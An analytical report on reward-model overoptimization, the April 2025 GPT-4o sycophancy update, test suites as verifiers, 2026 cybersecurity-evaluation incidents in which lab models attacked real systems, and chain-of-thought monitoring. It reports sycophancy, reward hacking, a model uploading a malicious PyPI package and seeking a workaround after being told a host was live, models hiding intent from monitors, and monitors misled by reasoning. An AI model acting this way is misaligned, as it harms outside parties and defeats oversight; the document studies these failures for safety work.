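The law describes the decline after somebody has measured a and b, which requires access to the true reward. A developer would rather know the limit beforehand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the gain over the starting model can't exceed roughly

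s · √(2 · min(K, log 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M comes from a counting argument. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so one can do no better than pick the best of 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

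If p is 1, this limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The experiments tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew with √(log M) as predicted, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. But log M without the square root fit that proxy's results almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They involved no human preferences or policy training. The theory also leaves p unknown, so a developer can use it to adjust a working budget when the dataset grows, but not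 to set the initial budget.

### Why low error is not enough

Low average error in a reward model does not make these precautions unnecessary. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any given average error, some realistic data distributions still allow optimization to do serious harm.

The proof puts the reward model's error on answers that are rare in the data. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.5, and one answer in 10,000 belongs to a bad kind with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every ordinary answer correctly but gives the bad kind a score of 2. Its average error is only 0.0002. A test set of 2,000 answers has just an 18 percent chance of containing even one bad answer, but a language model that maximizes the score will produce only bad answers.

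An average error below 0.00005 would prevent this, because the reward model could not then score the bad kind of answer above the ordinary kind. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest bad answers. A particular answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no test set could establish an average error that small.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers penalize the language model for moving away from the starting model. With a KL penalty of strength β, training aims to maximize

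average score − β × KL divergence

The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the products to add up to 1. In the example above, bad answers would make up 0.2 percent of the output at β = 0.5, 15 percent at β = 0.2 and 99.7 percent at β = 0.1. A strong penalty keeps bad answers rare here, but it would hold back real improvements just as much, and the developer can't tell from the scores which value of β is safe.

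### KL penalties, new labels and reweighting

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not raise the gold score that the model reached at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, not whether the reward model is still accurate on the new outputs. A model can therefore exploit a mistake in the reward model while staying within a tight KL limit, and a large divergence may reflect only a harmless change in style.

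The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimized model's answers and retrain the reward model, so that the range of answers it can judge reliably moves with the optimization. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds then adds b · d · log k to the true reward. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, reinforcement learning to d = 4 gives a true reward of 2.6 in one round and 4.0 in four. They derived this gain from the formula and did not test it. New human labels take time and money, so others have looked for methods that reuse the old ones.

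Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting to the old comparisons, as Leong did for safety classifiers. The weight of a pair is

w = [π_new(y_w) · π_new(y_l)] / [π_old(y_w) · π_old(y_l)]

where π is the probability that each language model gives to an answer. A reward model of limited size can't be accurate everywhere, and the weights direct its effort to the region the language model has moved into. In their method, developers train the language model, retrain the reward model with these weights, and continue. They also measure the KL penalty from the current model instead of the original one.

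In a reinforcement learning test on a summarization task, a gold model compared summaries from a model of 1 billion parameters with reference summaries. It chose the trained model's summaries 62.9 percent of the time after standard training and 73.6 percent after three stages of the proposed method. The method also improved results when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judgments.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, standard training won 59.6 percent of the time and two stages of the full method won 68.6 percent. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the reference point of the KL penalty gave 67.5 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of about one point between the last two means little. The raw weights also vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight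 of one million into 1.014, which leaves almost no correction. Leong's weights also ended up nearly equal, though for a different reason. No weighting can supply information about answers too rare to appear in the data.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model throughout training, using the language model's internal states as input and no new labels. This raised the win rate on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percent. However, for each prompt, the update treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected. If the reward model already overrates flattery, training on these pairs would reinforce that error.

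### Does the uncertainty grow in the right places?

A reward model could also report how uncertain it is, so that training can discount doubtful scores. Developers often train several reward models, an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining the scores are special or limiting cases of one formula:

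cautious score = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

β is equal to the strength of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty lets the language model move further from the reference model, so the formula becomes more cautious. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −1.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Cautious score | 0.43 | −0.60 |
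| Average − variance/(2β) | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The third rule is exact for normal distributions and approximate for others. At β = 0.25 it gives a score lower than any of the ten models gave, and the evidence can't justify a score that low.

If all ten models give a bad answer a score of 2, every rule in the table also returns 2. This is a serious possibility because the models usually learn from the same comparisons and often share most of their weights. The paper by Hahami and colleagues is purely theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments in which models in an ensemble failed in the same way, as the two navigation units on Ariane 5 did.

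*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. Two use ensembles, one randomly switches off parts of the network, and one uses Bayesian statistics. None was consistently best. Starting from a model already tuned to score answers often mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper tests the methods only on fixed datasets, leaving out reinforcement learning so that its complications don't obscure the quality of the estimates. That is a sensible way to choose between methods, but it can't show whether the uncertainty rises when an optimizer finds a new kind of mistake.

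Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to build the uncertainty into training. Their example is a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. A common training method compares each score with the average of its group, here 9, and divides by the spread. The helpful answer gets −0.15 and the bloated one +1.66, so training pushes the language model towards the bloated one. Pan and colleagues have the reward model output a range instead of a single score, and multiply each answer's influence by

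signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance is calculated from the width of the range. If the signal variance is 10, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 91 percent of its influence, and an answer with a noise variance of 90 keeps 10 percent.

Pan and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the width of the reward range, and they prove that the range contains the true reward at a chosen rate. The proof assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration data, an assumption that optimization undermines. On all three datasets, their method predicted ratings better than the alternatives for the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty. On one dataset, R² rose from 0.527 to 0.543. They also claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking (high scores without real quality), but these prediction results come from fixed data.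 They acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the ranges unreliable.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network should do this well for answers like those it has seen and badly for strange ones, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the score:

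cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)²

The test used best-of-n sampling with up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. The network was trained only on answers to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The other two test sets had harder math problems (MATH-500) and many kinds of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

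| Selection by | GSM8K, best n and 512 | MATH-500, best n and 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. This is the decline that Gao and colleagues described, measured here by correct answers instead of a gold model's score. The penalty helped on every dataset, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. On those two, the penalty reduced the damage from the reward model without making its scores informative.

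The penalty favors familiar formats, so part of the improvement may come from selecting answers that follow the formatting instructions. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That solution also lacked the required format for the final answer.

The penalty can also fail if the small network becomes too accurate. Larger versions reproduced the representations more accurately, even for unusual answers, and selected fewer correct answers. Yu and colleagues also applied the penalty only to answers from a fixed language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model could gradually learn to write bad answers whose representations the network reproduces accurately, and this experiment doesn't test for that. The penalty may also reject a good answer because it is original.

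### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The gold-model experiments assume that the labels express what people really want. That assumption caused problems when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

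OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

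OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.8. With a 20 percent weight on user feedback, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.64 to 0.56. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. If two changes each put 20 percent of the weight on user feedback, each would look fine when tested alone, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher.

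Before launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behavior looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

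The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to training, and a model trained to earn approval should score well on that feedback. Tesla's visibility detector probably has a similar weakness. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found the failure quickly because the flattery was obvious to many users. A subtler change that people enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

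Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behavior already had a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test that connected this section to the decision to launch. It has since said that it will add such tests, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and act on testers' impressions even when the metrics look good.

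Better uncertainty estimates would probably not have helped. Many users approved of the flattering answers, so a reward model could have predicted their feedback confidently and correctly. The false assumption was that immediate approval reflects what is good for users. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Gao and colleagues had named this gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their experiments.

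### Test suites as verifiers

For some tasks, developers can replace learned preferences with a program that checks the answer. In software development, this is usually a test suite, which runs the new code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Flattery doesn't affect the result, and a person can read and correct each test. But a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a proof checker can confirm a property for every input. The test suite's domain of validity is the set of programs that pass the tests exactly when they solve the task.

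A test suite can wrongly reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real projects. Software developers had screened the tasks for fairness, but OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a task requires an error message and the test accepts only one wording, which the task doesn't specify.

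Such tests fail closed, meaning that they reject correct solutions. If the tests for 10 percent of the tasks require an unstated detail, a model that solves every task from its description can score at most 90 percent without guessing any of those details. A score of 95 percent would then suggest lucky guesses or knowledge of the expected solutions rather than greater skill. In training, the same tests would penalize correct programs and reward guessing the unstated details.

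Tests can also accept incorrect programs, and this error matters more under optimization. For example, a language model might keep writing programs until one passes a test suite that accepts every correct program and 0.5 percent of incorrect ones.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 17% |

The test suite is the same in every row. On easy tasks, a pass is excellent evidence that the program is correct, but on very hard ones most passing programs are wrong. Developers who measure a test suite's reliability on tasks the model usually solves will therefore overestimate it on tasks the model rarely solves. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for passing may learn to produce wrong programs that the tests accept. The 0.5 percent would then rise, and so would the reported pass rate.

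Developers can look for both errors by having people review a sample of passing and failing programs, and by keeping some tests hidden from training. A program that passes the training tests but fails the hidden ones is worth reviewing, though the hidden tests may be too strict. If developers keep choosing models by their results on the hidden tests, they start optimizing against those tests too.

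## Isolated tests and unrewarded reasoning at AI laboratories

Before releasing a language model, AI laboratories test whether it can do dangerous work, such as carrying out a cyberattack. They switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and they rely on isolation to keep it away from real systems. Laboratories also run monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts. These monitors are more reliable if training has never rewarded or punished the model for that reasoning. In 2026, laboratories disclosed that isolation had failed and that training had rewarded or punished written reasoning, in both cases without raising an alarm.

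### An open connection in a sealed exercise

The isolation failures occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several laboratories. In these exercises, a model must find a piece of secret information in a made-up scenario. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits.

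Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that machines in the exercises could in fact reach the internet, and attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional company also shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that Irregular normally checks that such names are unused, but missed this site because it was not widely known. Even if a name is unused when checked, someone could register it later.

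Irregular allows controlled internet access in some tests because real attackers use the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says that these models were not supposed to get online, so the problem looks more like a requirement that nobody had clearly recorded and checked than a disagreement.

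### Six months without an alarm

The earliest known incident at Anthropic happened in January 2026, but the company did not look for any until July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts and stopped its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

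That review covered 141,006 runs but missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

The same problem affected other laboratories. OpenAI learned from Irregular on July 29 that its models had also reached a real website after being unintentionally connected to the internet (OpenAI, 2026). Meta attributed an incident with one of its own models to a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). On September 18, Google confirmed three incidents from May. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July, so the public learned of Google's cases about seven weeks after that.

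The incidents were hard to find by sampling. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, someone reading 1,000 complete transcripts chosen at random would have had less than a 10 percent chance of finding an incident.

### What the models could have noticed

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic compares what the four models wrote about their surroundings with what they did.

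| Model | How its reasoning described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

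Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Before the upload, the site's bot protection led the model to write that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it decided that the site was probably simulated. It did not recognize the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that the environment was staged.

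Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1 percent of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies to judge, while the original model ignored the question in 27 percent of its actions. But in the remaining 72 percent, it described real systems as part of the simulation. The evidence in the internal research model's run was more mixed and included replies that seemed too fast for a real network. Copies of that model judged 66 percent of the evidence to be real, compared with 31 percent during the run.

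A false belief about the environment doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. When told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped uploading by the original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

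Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but wrongly assumed it had permission to engage the company's systems. Adding a registration record for the company hardly changed how often it did so, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An effective warning therefore had to correct the particular false assumption the model had made.

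### Two judgments of the same behavior

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had acted on a false description of their surroundings. By September, it judged the behavior misaligned, citing biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. It found no coordination, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempts to hide what had happened. Anthropic also regretted its earlier claims about what the models believed, because it had based those claims only on what the models said.

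According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google did not consider its cases misalignment and said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. This may be right, but Anthropic had also been reassured when the internal research model stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. One instance of a model stopping is therefore weak evidence of how it usually behaves, and Xinhua's report mentions no similar replays by Google.

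### Changes to the tests

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them under new rules, which it also asks outside testers to follow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Exercises run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close supervision, and reports any way out.
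- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- Prompts state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches the run and can end it.

Prompts should give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". A misconfiguration can make the claim false, and the model then reasons from a false premise. The instruction applies whatever the network settings are.

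Stating the limits once may not be enough. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays. When three more turns followed the reminder, the share fell to 40 percent. The model was already pursuing its plan in these replays, so a limit stated at the start might work better, but these runs went on for hundreds or thousands of actions.

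### What a network test would miss

The simplest automatic check is a script that tries to contact an outside server before each run and lets the run start only if every attempt fails. It would very probably have exposed the open connections in Irregular's exercises if it had run on every machine. The internal research model got online through its target machines, so a test from only the model's own machine could have missed the connection.

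A test before the run can't detect a connection that opens later, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. It also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, because a model can find a way around a configuration that was correct at the start.

Checking beforehand that the exercise has a solution has the same weakness. Both exercises were presumably solvable at the start, but the internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Opus 4.6 then tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times. In replays where the internal research model had a permitted way to quit, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone.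 A working way to quit might therefore have prevented more harm than another test of the network.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models live internet access during an evaluation so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. A network test would not have revealed the problem, because the network was working as planned. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI notes that the prompt had named systems that were out of scope but had not explained how the models could use the open internet.

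Monitoring the run itself is hard because the model is supposed to attack something. Anthropic's standard classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise, so they would also have stopped a properly isolated test. Monitoring is harder still when incidents are rare. If one run in 10,000 involves an incident, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs produces about 100 false alarms for each real case. In an exercise that should be sealed, a rule that stops any traffic to an outside address avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on whether an action is malicious.

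### Why written reasoning can help a monitor

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might distinguish an authorized attack from a reckless one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe when this can work in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing down intermediate steps, so a harmful plan that difficult has to leave traces in the text. On easier tasks, the monitor depends on the model's tendency to write its plans down anyway. Korbak and colleagues warn that training on the content of the reasoning could weaken this tendency, and that models that reason without words could leave no traces at all.

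Research by OpenAI supports the warning about training. Its reasoning models often stated plans to cheat openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and another language model could flag them. But when researchers applied strong training pressure to the reasoning itself, models could learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave. The monitor then lets the misbehavior through, and the drop in alarms looks like an improvement.

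Developers have since proposed ways to measure how much a monitor can learn. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test. Intervention tests change something that affects the model's behavior, such as a hint in the prompt, and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence. Process tests look for the steps needed to reach an answer, and outcome-property tests check whether a monitor can identify a property of the result, such as cheating. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and code for their metric, g-mean². This squared geometric mean is the share of relevant cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

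OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. A model that can't do this should have more trouble deceiving a monitor. Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during the reinforcement learning of one small open model. That is encouraging, but the training was on mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about training that rewards the reasoning directly.

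Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions with the reasoning included, compared with about 50 percent with the reasoning removed. The model's repeated statements about a simulation had led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. In the internal research model's case, the reasoning helped, because the monitor caught the incident only when the model's reasoning described the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases.

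### When reward code could read the reasoning

Developers usually try to keep a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), out of reward calculations during reinforcement learning. Several 2026 disclosures describe mistakes that let it in. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's cases. Its figure of about 8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

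The last column below gives the chance that an auditor inspecting 100 randomly chosen training episodes would see at least one in which the reward code received the reasoning.

| Models | Share of training exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | At least 94% |
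| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

The 2.7 percent figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes secondhand from a summary by Webull, a trading platform. It is a lower bound, so it doesn't establish that exposure had fallen since Mythos Preview. Webull also says that new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1 percent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists a section on the same problem in Anthropic's August report.

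Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required every reward to follow an agreed specification. Redwood Research cites no experiment that measured how the exposure changed the Claude models. One of its researchers suspects that these models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but thinks other parts of their training are mainly responsible. Mythos 5, the model whose reasoning misled the monitor, is also on this list. Anthropic found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning, and nothing published connects that reasoning to the leak.

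OpenAI found its own mistake by building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI then found no easily measured effect on the rewards from access to the reasoning, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

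The reviewer largely agrees that serious damage is unlikely, but describes a case the tests could miss. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. That would be 15 episodes per million, too few to show up in the average reward. Frontier training is so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning this desire, while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning statements like these at perhaps 3 percent. The main harm would be lost evidence, since such a model might still reveal a harmful action while planning it.

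### Auditing what the reward code receives

Redwood Research estimates that somebody could have noticed the 8 percent leak in a few hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The auditor would also have to know what counts as a fault. With the earlier Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on whether to keep the reasoning out of the rewards, so an audit could have found the exposure and still approved it.

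If 0.01 percent of episodes are affected, an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The earlier Opus 4.6 error was this rare, but it was concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood Research thinks it could still have affected behavior. Redwood suggests that auditors give extra attention to such influential stages.

Another check changes the reasoning in a recorded episode, and nothing else, then recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward code must have read the reasoning. A program can repeat this for many episodes, but the result depends on which changes it makes. For example, replacing one ordinary argument with another wouldn't expose a grader that reacts only to statements about seeking power. A more direct test would place a unique string in the reasoning and search for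 it in everything the reward code receives, though this would miss a summary of the reasoning that left out the string.

These audits check only whether the reward was computed directly from the reasoning. If a model does some of its thinking in its visible answer, training on the answer can shape that thinking, and the effect can spread to the private reasoning. A new model can also learn to leave things out of its reasoning by training on text from an older model that already does so. In both cases, the audit would correctly report that the reward code never received the reasoning, but the monitor could still have less to read.
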